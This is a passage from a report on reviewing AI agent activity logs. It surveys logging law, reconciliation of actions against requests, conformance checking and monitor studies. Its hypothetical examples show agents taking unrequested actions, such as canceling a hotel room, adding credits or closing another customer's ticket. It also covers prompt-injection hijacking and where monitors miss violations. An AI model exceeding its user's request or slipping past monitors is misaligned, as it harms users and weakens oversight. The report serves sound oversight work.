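Because Article 12 is general, technical standards will largely determine what a compliant log looks like. The main one is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 18, 2025, and February 10, 2026, according to the draft's cover (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The draft is more promising for log review than the Act itself. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes a user's request and its result among the events that trigger a log entry. But a trigger determines only when the software writes an entry, and the draft covers the entry's contents separately. An entry might note that a request arrived at 2 p.m. without reproducing it. For the recruiting agent, such an entry would show only that somebody had asked for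 something shortly before the emails went out.

A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and connects it to the Act. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate requirements for events that help deployers monitor a system and for reassessing over time which events to log. Companies that follow a harmonized European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on June 5 that neither standard was finished, with the international one in final draft and the European one out for comment. DIN still lists the German version of the international standard as a project.

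### Health records and securities orders

Some older laws already apply to AI agents because they regulate records or transactions, regardless of the software involved. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. A separate provision requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs. The rule applies whether a nurse or an agent opens a patient's chart.

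HIPAA is therefore stricter than the EU AI Act about reviewing logs, but it does no more to ensure that they preserve the user's request. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move Tuesday's appointments, and the agent also opens a patient's psychiatric notes. A compliant log might show that the scheduling agent opened the notes at 10:14. A reviewer could find that suspicious, because rescheduling rarely requires psychiatric notes, but would have to look elsewhere for what the clinic had asked. HIPAA also requires a unique identifier for each user, which supports giving an agent its own account. Organizations must keep certain compliance documents for six years, but HIPAA sets no explicit retention period for raw activity logs.

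Securities law requires records that are much closer to what a reviewer needs. Rule 17a-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to make a memorandum of every customer order, whether or not they execute it. The memorandum records the order's terms and any changes to the order, the account, the time the firm received the order, and who entered or accepted it. If the firm placed the order at its own discretion, the memorandum must show that too. Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep these memoranda for at least three years.

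If a customer asks an agent to sell 100 shares, and the agent sells them and puts the proceeds in a bond fund, the firm needs a memorandum for each trade. The customer gave no instruction for the purchase, so its memorandum will be missing, false or marked as discretionary. A reviewer can check each possibility against the customer's messages and the authority the customer gave the firm. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, also requires supervisors to review the firm's trades under Rule 3110.

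The order rule works because orders are standardized and have few terms. It covers very little else that an agent might do at a brokerage. Deleting an analyst's spreadsheet, for example, would not produce an order memorandum. Firms must also keep communications about their business, which may include an employee's prompt to an agent, but regulators wrote that rule with letters and emails in mind.

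In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority, and that their multistep reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider ways to track agents' actions and decisions, and it called logging prompts and outputs a useful practice for generative AI. This guidance creates no new legal duty, but a firm that followed it would have most of what a reviewer needs.

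### Proposals written for agents

The idea of logging agents' activity for governance goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes three ways to learn where, why and by whom agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Each can take several forms, and the more informative ones are generally more intrusive.

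This trade-off affects whether reviewers can use activity logs to detect unrequested actions. A log that lists only which tools an agent used reveals fairly little about its user, but reviewers could not tell from it that nobody had asked for the hotel cancellation. They could tell from a full record, which would also expose much more about the manager.

Chan and colleagues also discuss how logging could concentrate power, since whoever holds the logs of millions of agents can learn what a large part of the economy is doing. Leaving the logs with individual users would avoid this, but users who run agents on their own computers may not keep any. They therefore consider what companies that supply computing power or software services could record. These records would fill some of the gaps but give large intermediaries even more information.

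*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) extends the idea, starting from what an investigator would need after an incident. It divides the causes of incidents into three groups: system factors, such as the data used to train the model; contextual factors, such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted.

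The agent might have canceled the hotel room because training taught the model to tidy up itineraries, because a web page contained a hidden instruction to cancel, or because the agent misread "Book me a train to Boston." To tell which happened, an investigator would need the manager's prompt, the page, the agent's reasoning text and details of the model and tools. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

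This proposal would help a reviewer more than the others, because it treats user prompts and reasoning text as evidence. But it is designed to explain incidents that somebody has already noticed, so a company could keep every item on the list and never learn of the canceled room unless the manager complained.

Government frameworks for agents have so far been less specific. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organizations to limit what agents can do, keep people accountable for them and monitor them after deployment, but it sets no minimum contents or retention period for logs. The US standards institute NIST raised the question of requests more directly in a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorization. NIST asked how agents could log their actions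 and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorization. An answer to the second question would help log review, although an authorization is not the same as a request.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What the log must contain | Retention | Must it keep the request? | Must anyone review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risks, changes and monitoring | At least six months | Not explicitly | Deployers must monitor operation, but not explicitly through logs |
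| HIPAA Security Rule | Most US healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems with electronic health information | No explicit period for raw logs | No | Yes, regularly |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms | Terms, account, times and people involved for each order | At least three years for order memoranda | Yes, for orders | Yes, supervisors review trades |
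| *Visibility into AI Agents* | Nobody (proposal) | Some or all of the agent's activity | No binding period | Only in the more intrusive forms | No |
| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Nobody (proposal) | Activity logs, system documentation, tool information | No binding period | Yes | Only after an incident |
| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody (voluntary) | No fixed minimum | No binding period | No fixed rule | It recommends monitoring |
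| NIST concept paper | Nobody (consultation) | It asks how to record actions and intent | No binding period | It asks how to link actions to authorization | No |

### Objections to mandatory logging

A log that can reveal an agent's unrequested actions can also reveal private information about the people who use the agent. If an employee asks an agent to draft a complaint about a manager, or to explain a medical bill during lunch, a full transcript puts that request in the employer's files. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this notice does not give workers a way to refuse the system.

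A company can store the content separately and restrict access to it, which protects employees from curious colleagues but less so from the company itself or the state. The 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office to copy records during inspections and to order operators under its supervision to retain any data it considers necessary for assessing compliance. Investigators could hardly work without these powers, which have legal safeguards, but the powers still make it risky to collect more than a reviewer would use. A rule requiring companies to log the verbatim request for actions that move money, send messages or change records would be easier to justify than one requiring them to log every conversation.

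Cost is a more serious objection for small firms, though mainly because of staff time, since text is cheap to store. If a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and somebody spends five minutes on each of a random 1%, the reading takes more than eight hours a day. A firm with 200 runs a day would need only ten minutes for the same share, but the cost of setting up the logs and working out which rules apply would not fall nearly as much. The amended Act lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but it does not exempt them from keeping logs.

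The best-supported objection is that nobody will read the logs. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital operator, paid $5.5 million to settle a HIPAA case with the US Department of Health and Human Services. Somebody had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records daily from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. The department found that Memorial had failed to review its activity records regularly, although it had identified the problem in its own risk analyses for years.

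Similar neglect seems likely with agents. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Unread logs are still worth keeping because a company can search them once it has a reason to, as Anthropic did when it found the Philadelphia tip. But Memorial already had a legal duty to review its logs, so adding the same duty to AI law would probably not be enough. Regulators could also ask for evidence that someone read the logs, such as a dated list of the runs a named reviewer checked and what the reviewer concluded about each. Brokerage supervisors already document their trade reviews similarly.

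## Matching each action to a request

Reconciliation means matching each recorded action to a request and listing the actions that remain unmatched. A brokerage supervisor can check a trade against the customer's order because the law makes the firm keep a record of both. For most other work that agents do, a reviewer has to put together the requests and actions to compare. Reconciliation is particularly useful for finding unrequested actions because an action can be listed even if it looks normal and breaks no written rule.

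Accountants check suppliers' invoices in a similar way, using a three-way match. Before a company pays, a clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order, which lists what the company asked for, and the warehouse's receipt, which lists what arrived. Suppose the company ordered 100 chairs, the warehouse received 90, and the invoice charges for 100 chairs and an assembly service. The clerk pays for 90 chairs, queries the other 10, and asks who ordered the assembly. The clerk can find the assembly charge without suspecting the supplier, because no line of the order matches it.

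For an agent, the request corresponds to the purchase order, and the independent logs correspond to the receipt. The agent's own log and final message correspond to the invoice, since they come from the party whose work is under review.

### The reconciliation procedure

1. **List the permitted effects.** From the request and the standing instructions, the reviewer writes down each change the agent may make and each kind of information it may read or send, with the system, the target and any limit. Implied steps belong on the list too.
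2. **Collect the actions.** The reviewer takes everything the agent and its sub-agents did from the independent logs. The search should continue past the end of the run, because an agent can schedule an action for later.
3. **Match them.** The reviewer pairs each action with an entry for the same system, target and kind of action. An entry covers one action unless it says otherwise, so a second refund of the same order remains unmatched.
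4. **Sort what is left.** An action with no entry is an unexplained action. An entry with no action is a missing action. If a pair agrees on the kind of action but not on the amount, the recipient or some other particular, it has a wrong detail.

Reviewers then compare the requests and the independent log with the agent's own log. An action that appears only in the independent log may have bypassed the agent's logging, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

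Missing actions matter even to a reviewer who is looking only for extra ones. If a customer confirms receiving a refund that isn't in the reviewer's copy of the payment log, the copy is incomplete and may lack unrequested actions too. Actions with wrong details are mostly mistakes, like the train ticket for Wednesday, but some are forbidden, like the $140 ticket bought under a $100 limit.

### A refund with three extra steps

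Suppose a support agent receives the instruction "Refund order 4417 and tell the customer." The reviewer lists four permitted steps, two of them implied by the instruction, but finds seven actions in the logs.

| Permitted step | Logged action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| View the order | Viewed order 4417 | Match |
| Check how the customer paid | Viewed the payment for order 4417 | Match |
| Refund the payment | Refunded $60 for order 4417 | Match |
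| None | Added a $25 goodwill credit to the customer's account | Unexplained |
| None | Changed the customer's delivery address | Unexplained |
| Tell the customer | Emailed the customer about the refund | Match |
| None | Closed ticket 9032, opened by another customer | Unexplained |

Each of the three unexplained actions could still have a legitimate explanation, so none is a finding yet. The company's support rules might allow a credit after a late delivery, and the customer might have supplied a new address in the same message. Closing another customer's ticket is harder to connect to a refund, but a colleague could have asked the agent to do it in a separate request. The reviewer should therefore compare the three actions with the other requests the agent received that day before investigating further.

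When the logs have separate fields for order numbers, amounts and recipients, a short script can do most of this matching. Matching is harder when the only record is a long transcript. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a small language model turn each stored run into a ledger, a factual account of every action with its target, amount and outcome. The model wrote the ledgers without being given the rules reviewers would later want to check. It then checked each rule using only the ledger.

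One of the rules forbids the agent from emailing anyone whose address does not appear in the user's messages, so checking it means comparing the recipients with the addresses in those messages. On 300 runs, half of which contained a hidden side task, the model reached an AUC of 0.840 with ledgers and 0.591 when it reread the full record. AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen violation a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

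However, ledgers did no better than rereading on two similar rules, about emails to outside addresses and about addresses written into spreadsheets. They also failed when the evidence was in the content of a message or in long tool outputs, and when they did not record who had taken each action. Their more dependable advantage is efficiency, since checking a run against eight rules with a ledger took about a fifth as much text processing as rereading the run eight times.

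Nagarajan and colleagues found the correct answers for the email rule with a script that compared every recipient with the addresses in the user's messages. A company that logs recipients in a separate field could check this rule with such a script instead of a model.

### Conformance checking and its score

Process mining, the study of business processes through their logs, offers a general method for comparisons like the one in the table. Conformance checking compares a log with a process model, which describes the sequences of steps that a process allows. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe alignment as the state of the art. An alignment sets the log beside the allowed sequence that is closest to it, using three kinds of "move":

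- A synchronous move pairs a logged action with a step in the model.
- A log move is a logged action with no counterpart in the model.
- A model move is a step in the model with no counterpart in the log.

The refund run has four synchronous moves, three log moves and no model moves. Log moves correspond to unexplained actions, and model moves correspond to missing actions.

Each log move and model move has a penalty, and an algorithm searches for the alignment with the lowest total. This helps when a process allows several routes. If the company lets agents refund either to a card or as store credit, the algorithm matches the log to whichever route gives the lower total penalty.

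The result can then become a single score called fitness, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 minus the cost of the best alignment divided by the cost of matching nothing at all. If every unmatched item costs 1, the refund run has a best cost of 3. Matching nothing would leave all seven logged actions and all four permitted steps unmatched, at a cost of 11:

fitness = 1 − 3 / (7 + 4) = 0.73

Now suppose another agent carries out 200 expected steps and also deletes a customer's account. Its log has 201 actions and its model has 200 steps:

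fitness = 1 − 1 / (201 + 200) = 0.998

A manager who sorted runs by fitness would open the refund first and might never reach the deletion. Averaging the scores makes this problem worse, because 999 perfect runs and one that scores 0.73 have an average of 0.9997.

Assigning different costs to different deviations helps only a little. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) uses the cost function to express how severe a deviation is, so a company could assign a cost of 50 to deleting an account. The longer run would then score 1 − 50 / (250 + 200) = 0.89, still higher than the refund run's score. The company would also have had to anticipate the deletion to set its cost. A reviewer should therefore work from the list of unmatched actions, starting with the most consequential, and keep the score for broad questions, such as whether a software update has made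 agents deviate more often.

An alignment that compares only step names also misses wrong details, so a refund of $600 instead of $60 would still be a synchronous move. *CoCoMoT* (2021) describes alignments that also consider data values, in which the cost function can penalize a matched step with the wrong values. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses this kind of penalty to measure how far an agent's tool calls are from a reference sequence. An extra or missing call adds 1 to the distance, and the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. The distance is part of a reward for training agents, where partial credit is helpful, but it would mislead a reviewer because refunding the wrong customer would count half as much as an unneeded lookup.

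The order of steps can cause false alarms too. If the model puts the refund before the email and the agent sends the email first, the alignment will contain a log move and a model move, even though the manager requested both actions. The model should specify an order only where it matters.

Rehse and colleagues note that companies still make little use of conformance checking, partly because it depends on process models that may not exist. This is a serious obstacle with agents, because a company may have a written process for refunds, but hardly anyone has one for a request like "sort out my inbox."

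### Explaining access to hospital records

In hospitals, a reviewer may have a clear log but no request to compare it with. The log records who opened which patient's chart, but usually not why, because asking doctors to enter a reason every time would be a large burden. Strict limits on access could delay care, so many more employees can open a chart than have a reason to.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, searched the hospital's other records for the reasons employees opened patients' charts. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's chart, and the appointments table shows that Alice had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access. They call a general pattern of this kind an explanation template, a database query that must connect the patient to the employee who opened the chart. An appointment with a different doctor would not be enough unless another record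 showed that the two doctors worked together.

A test of the idea used a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the charts of 124,000 patients. Simple templates based on appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person explained 90% of all accesses. Many of the rest came from nurses, whose names do not appear on appointments. To cover them, an algorithm grouped employees who often opened the same charts, which produced recognizable teams such as the cancer center. With these groups, the templates explained over 94% of accesses on the final day.

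The 94% is high largely because most accesses were repeats, and the templates counted an employee's earlier access to a chart as an explanation for opening it again. If a nurse looked up a neighbor on Monday without a reason, the templates would treat a second look on Tuesday as explained. The simple templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. A reviewer of agents should avoid the equivalent rule, that an agent may change a customer's account because it has done so before.

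Even a small unexplained share can be too much to read. At Michigan's 4.5 million accesses a week, 6% is 270,000. Fabbri later founded a company, Maize Analytics, based on the method. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a slide promoting the product, says that it filters out 95–99% of accesses and ranks the rest by suspiciousness. That would still leave Michigan with between 45,000 and 225,000 a week, so reviewers would need the ranking to decide which to read first.

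If a company did not log the requests an agent received, other records, such as a calendar entry, a purchase approval or a customer's email, may explain what the agent did. These are weaker evidence than the request itself. A patient's appointment, for example, is a plausible reason for an agent to open the patient's chart, but it does not show that anybody asked the agent to open it.

### Checking a declared purpose

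Some systems do record a reason, but the person who gives it may be lying or mistaken. *Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) describes a way to check whether the rest of the log fits the reason. In its example, a patient, Jane, has not agreed to let the hospital use her records for research. Bob, a cardiologist, is looking for candidates for a clinical trial. He opens Jane's chart and gives "treatment" as the purpose, and the access controls let him in because cardiologists may read charts for treatment.

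Every log entry records its task and its case, meaning one patient's passage through a process. An algorithm replays each case's entries through the hospital's written process for the case's purpose. Jane's real treatment, case HT-1, passes because a general practitioner sees her and refers her to Bob, who orders a scan and makes a diagnosis. Bob's search for trial candidates appears as case HT-11, whose only entry is his reading of Jane's chart. The algorithm reports an infringement because a cardiologist's examination with no visit or referral before it is not a valid treatment.

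The method can catch an agent that cites a legitimate job as cover for something else. If an agent opened a payment record "for refund processing" without an earlier refund request, the replay would fail. The method is worse at finding extra actions within a real job. Petković and colleagues allow any action inside an active task, because listing every permitted action would make the process models hard to maintain. The goodwill credit would therefore pass if the agent issued it while the refund task was open.

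The protection is also weaker with agents. Bob cannot easily fake a whole treatment, because he would have to persuade a general practitioner and a radiologist to collude. But a single support agent may have permission to open the ticket, approve the refund and close the case, so it could produce a complete, valid-looking process by itself. Requiring a different person or system to create the case would restore some of the protection.

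### Intent Profiles

A company that runs one agent on thousands of requests can describe the agent's role once and compare every run with that description. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft, call such a description an Intent Profile. A language model extracts it from the organization's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organization's policies come first and the developer's configuration last. The profile has five parts, which for the support agent might read:

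- **Purpose:** resolve customers' problems with orders.
- **Functions:** answer questions, issue refunds, update accounts.
- **Tools:** the refund tool, up to $200 per order.
- **Data:** only the records of the customer who wrote in.
- **Boundaries:** pass legal threats to a person.

A monitor then compares the interaction with the profile and gives it one of four labels. "Benign" means the behavior fits the profile. "Out-of-Scope" means it does not fit but nobody intended harm, as when a customer asks the support agent for tax advice. "Abusive" covers deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else, and "Malicious" covers explicit attacks, such as trying to steal data.

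Copty and colleagues tested detection after execution on over 10,000 runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Most runs contained a prompt injection, and the monitor had to identify the runs in which the agent had carried out the hidden instructions. For this test, they reduced the four labels to two, successful attacks and everything else.

| What the monitor compared the run with | AUC | Precision | Recall |
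|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the run itself | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor) | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| The Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile gave the best AUC, and organizing the configuration into a profile helped about as much as supplying the configuration did. Precision and recall depend on the score at which a monitor raises a flag, which was 0.5 for all four monitors. At that threshold, about 24 of every 100 flags from the profile-based monitor were wrong, compared with 4 for AlignmentCheck. The monitors' scores are not on a common scale, so a higher threshold might have suited the profile better. But a company that used the 0.5 threshold would get far fewer false alarms by comparing runs with the user's request.

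The test also provides little evidence about extra actions that an agent adds on its own. Every violation in it came from an injected instruction, and only 97 runs contained no attack. In the refund example, issuing credits and changing addresses are ordinary parts of a support agent's role, so both would probably fit its profile. Only the action involving the other customer's ticket would clearly breach the profile, and only because this profile limits the agent to one customer's records.

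A profile is more useful as the permanent part of the list of permitted effects. It can supply the standing instructions for every run, and reviewers can use it to identify users who ask for something the organization would not allow. Reviewers still have to use the request to determine which of its usual powers the agent needed for that run.

### Temporal rules

Some requirements concern the order or timing of actions. An agent might have to get approval before a large payment, or pay every valid invoice it receives. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation that engineers use to specify how software should behave over time. Its main symbols are □, "always," and ◇, "eventually." The rule that every refund must be followed by a message to the customer becomes:

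□(refund_issued → ◇ customer_told)

To audit a log, a language model first labels each step with the statements that are true of it, such as "refund_issued." An ordinary program then goes through the labels in order and tracks what each rule still requires. For example, if a rule requires a message to the customer after a refund, the program records the message as outstanding when it reaches the refund and clears that record when it reaches the message. If a rule fails, the program reports the rule and the steps that led to the failure, so a reviewer knows where to start.

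Alamdari and colleagues tested this combination of labels and rules on logs from agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked meals in a text game and performed simulated science experiments. It found violations more accurately than language models that read a whole log and judged it directly. Even with small labeling models, it matched or beat the largest judge models. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so their errors probably came from reasoning about sequences rather than recognizing events.

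A separate experiment used artificial logs to vary the distance between two related events. The accuracy of smaller models began to fall when the events were about 10 steps apart and eventually dropped almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate on simple rules, but their accuracy fell in the same way on complex ones. Several of the models in the log tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a program that applies a rule exactly needs little compute, and its accuracy does not fall as the log gets longer.

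The labels remain a weak point. Every model's labeling accuracy was only 77–79% in the trucking logs, compared with 98–99% in the science logs. Vague requirements are also hard to turn into formulas, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, and no formula captures an instruction such as "use your judgment about credits."

A log also can't prove that an agent broke a rule to do something "eventually", because the agent might do it after the log ends. Suppose the rule is that the agent must eventually tell customers about their refunds. If it refunded order 4417 and never told the customer, the program would report that the rule was neither satisfied nor violated yet, because the agent could still send the message tomorrow. For auditing, a company should give such rules a deadline, such as 24 hours.

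Temporal rules find forbidden actions and steps in the wrong order, but not extra actions. To catch those, a company could write a rule, □(change_made → change_permitted), which requires every change to be on the permitted list. That rule is reconciliation written in logical notation, and the reviewer would still have to supply the list.

### When the list is too strict or too loose

All of these methods depend on the list of permitted effects, but requests are seldom complete enough to produce one. "Refund order 4417 and tell the customer," read strictly, permits a refund and a message, which would leave five of the seven actions unexplained, including two lookups the agent needed to issue the refund. The request could also cover the credit and the new address if it is read as "resolve this customer's problem," and it would explain all seven actions if it is read as "look after the support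 queue."

Fabbri and LeFevre measured this trade-off. They mixed the real hospital log with an equal number of made-up accesses, random pairings of employees and patients, and counted how many of each the templates explained. The simplest templates, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the chart, explained 34% of real first accesses and very few made-up ones. Templates that combined two types of record explained 51%, and those that used the inferred teams explained 73%. But looser templates also explained more made-up accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre added laboratory, medication and radiology records, about a third of the accesses that one level of team grouping explained were made up.

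Random pairs are also an easy test, because an employee who snoops is more likely to look up a colleague or a patient on the same ward than a stranger across the hospital. An agent's extra actions likewise tend to concern the customer or trip it is already working on, and these are the actions a loose list is most likely to allow.

A sensible compromise is to be strict about matching changes and messages to requests and looser about reading, because agents read a great deal in ordinary work and most of it harms nobody. The exception is sensitive records, such as psychiatric notes that a scheduling agent has no reason to open. A company should list the systems that hold such records and apply the strict rule to reading them as well.

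A company can also make the list more accurate by using task templates for routine jobs, recording a plan before starting unusual jobs with serious consequences, and asking the requester afterwards about the few actions that nothing else explains.

**Task templates.** A template for refunds would list the lookups, the refund, the message and any credit that company policy allows, with blanks for the order number and amount. Once someone has written it, software can check thousands of refunds against it. Elkoussy and Perez generate their rules from 12 workflow templates that set the required calls, their order and their arguments. Their software reports the result for each rule as well as a weighted total, so a reviewer can see which step went wrong. But their templates involve simple arithmetic tools with a known correct sequence, and real requests are less clear-cut.

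Software can also propose templates by finding common patterns in past logs. In the Michigan data, it found 277 templates from six days of first accesses, few enough for an administrator to review, and most of them reappeared on other days. This is riskier with an agent. If a support agent has added a goodwill credit to every refund since it was installed, the software will propose a template that includes the credit as a normal part of a refund. A person who knows the company's policy therefore has to approve each template, and should not count an action's frequency in its favor.

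When a job has no template, the agent can list its intended actions before it starts, and the reviewer can later compare the log with this plan. Copty and colleagues describe a related system, Conseca, which generates a security policy for the agent's current purpose in a form that people can verify. A plan shows the requester the implied steps while there is still time to object. If the manager in the Boston example had seen "cancel hotel room" in a plan, they would probably have kept the booking.

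But a plan written by the agent is not a request. If the plan includes the goodwill credit and nobody reads it, the credit will match the plan and still be unrequested. Before anyone checks actions against the plan, the requester has to approve it or a reviewer has to reconcile it with the request. The company should also store the approved version where the agent cannot edit it. Plans can also go out of date. If the agent finds that order 4417 was already refunded, it should stop, and a reviewer should not treat the missing refund as a fault.

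**Asking afterwards.** The requester knows things that no record contains, such as a conversation in a corridor. Asking about every action would recreate the burden that hospitals tried to avoid, so the questions should cover only what templates and plans leave unexplained. Even then, a company with 10,000 runs a day would have 200 questions to ask daily if 2% of the runs left something unexplained.

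The answers are also less reliable than a record made at the time. People forget what they asked for, and managers may approve an action they never requested because they like the result, or blame the agent for a request they regret. The reviewer can reduce this problem by asking "What did you want done about this order?" before revealing what the agent did.

Sometimes the best person to ask is someone other than the requester. The manager who requested the refund may know nothing about ticket 9032, but the customer who opened it will know whether the problem was solved. Fabbri and LeFevre propose a similar check for hospitals. Patients would see who had opened their charts, with an explanation where the system could find one, and could report any access that looked suspicious.

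## Searching logs for unusual behaviour

Reconciliation needs a request, but many logs contain none, or only a vague one such as "sort out my inbox." A reviewer can still check whether an action is unusual. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a subject as suspect and worth investigating. A reviewer can compare an agent's behaviour with its own past runs, other runs of the same task, or a peer group, such as all of a company's travel-booking agents.

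Rarity is only indirect evidence that nobody asked for an action. If an AI travel agent cancels a hotel room in one run out of 2,000, the cancellation would stand out whether or not a manager had requested it. A search for rare actions would also miss an unrequested action that the agent performs every day.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) found that searching for unusual behavior can miss many hijacked tool calls that checking against the user's request would catch. Shavit assembled office sessions for 12 simulated users and inserted runs in which hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. One method checked each tool call against a plan that a language model drew up from the user's request. Several behavioral detectors instead compared the agent's choice of tools, arguments and timing with earlier activity.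 With every method set to flag 5% of normal calls, the check against the request caught 76% of the hijacked calls, and the behavioral detectors caught 7–12%.

The result was different when another person took over the session. The calls matched the intruder's own requests, so the request check did no better than chance, while the best behavioral detector caught 24%. Behavioral detection may therefore be more useful for detecting stolen accounts than for detecting agents that exceed their instructions.

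### Fixed rules and thresholds

The simplest approach is to decide in advance what would be unusual. A company might flag any refund above $200, any change to a customer's record at 3 a.m., or any run with more tool calls than 99.9% of last month's runs. Banks use similar rules. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that assigns a payment a fraud score of 0.95 if the card's previous payment was made on another continent less than an hour earlier.

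Rules take little compute, and a reviewer can see at once why a rule flagged an action, but they catch only what somebody thought of. *HSMLog* (2026) reports a test on logs from hardware security modules, devices that protect cryptographic keys. Policy checks alone produced no false alarms but caught only 21% of the anomalies. Adding a small language model that considered the surrounding log entries raised that to 96%.

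*From Noise to Signal* (2026) reports a test of the monitoring tool Wazuh and a Llama model from Meta on security logs. Wazuh caught 16 of 51 anomalous scenarios and raised one false alarm, while Llama caught 45 and raised two. The test had only 24 normal scenarios, too few to tell which would raise more false alarms in practice.

### Outlier scores and the isolation forest

A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for can describe each run with a row of numbers, called features, and search for rows unlike the rest. Useful features include the amount of money moved and counts of tool calls, changed records, and actions left unmatched after reconciliation.

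A popular way to score such rows is the isolation forest. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, observed that most earlier methods built a profile of normal data and looked for whatever did not fit. Their method instead measures how easily it can separate each point from the others:

1. Take a random sample of runs, such as 256.
2. Pick a feature at random and a random cutoff between its lowest and highest values, and split the runs at that cutoff.
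3. Keep splitting each group in the same way until every run is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.
4. Build many such trees, and average the number of cuts it takes to isolate each run.

Suppose one run changed 40 customer records and no other run in the sample changed more than 2. If a tree makes its first cut on the number of records changed, the cutoff has a 95% chance of falling between 2 and 40, which isolates that run immediately. Separating an ordinary run takes many more cuts because it has many close neighbors.

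The score for a run x is:

s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

Here E(h(x)) is the average number of cuts for that run, n is the sample size, and c(n) is the average number of cuts expected in a random tree of that size. c(n) equals 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a sample of 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A run that takes 4 cuts on average scores 2^(−4/10.2) = 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. According to the encyclopedia article *Isolation forest*, a run that scores close to 1 is very likely an anomaly, one that scores well below 0.5 is probably normal, and a sample in which every score is around 0.5 probably contains no anomalies.

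The method is fast and needs no labeled examples, but it can find only what the features capture. If the features count cancellations without recording what the agent canceled, then canceling the manager's hotel room looks the same as canceling a duplicate train ticket. Adding more features can also make unusual actions harder to find, because the random cuts then fall less often on the feature that matters.

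### Predicting the next log event

Counts also don't capture the order of events. A refund followed by an approval produces the same counts as an approval followed by a refund. Sequence models address this by learning which events usually follow which.

Much of this work goes back to DeepLog, a system that Min Du and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, on logs of normal operation. The network estimates the probability of each possible next event from the most recent events. DeepLog flags the next event if it is not among the few most probable.

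For example, after a support agent issues a refund, a model might give a 90% probability that the next event is an email to the customer, 6% that it is a goodwill credit, 3% that it is closing the ticket and 0.01% that it is deleting the account. If the system accepts the three most probable events, it will flag the deletion but not the credit. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of newer systems based on language models, describes a similar general procedure in which the system divides the log into sessions, converts each into a form the model can process, and calculates an anomaly score.

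Agents are harder to predict than most software. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* that an agent can take different steps on two runs even with the same model, instructions and query. Many harmless actions are therefore improbable.

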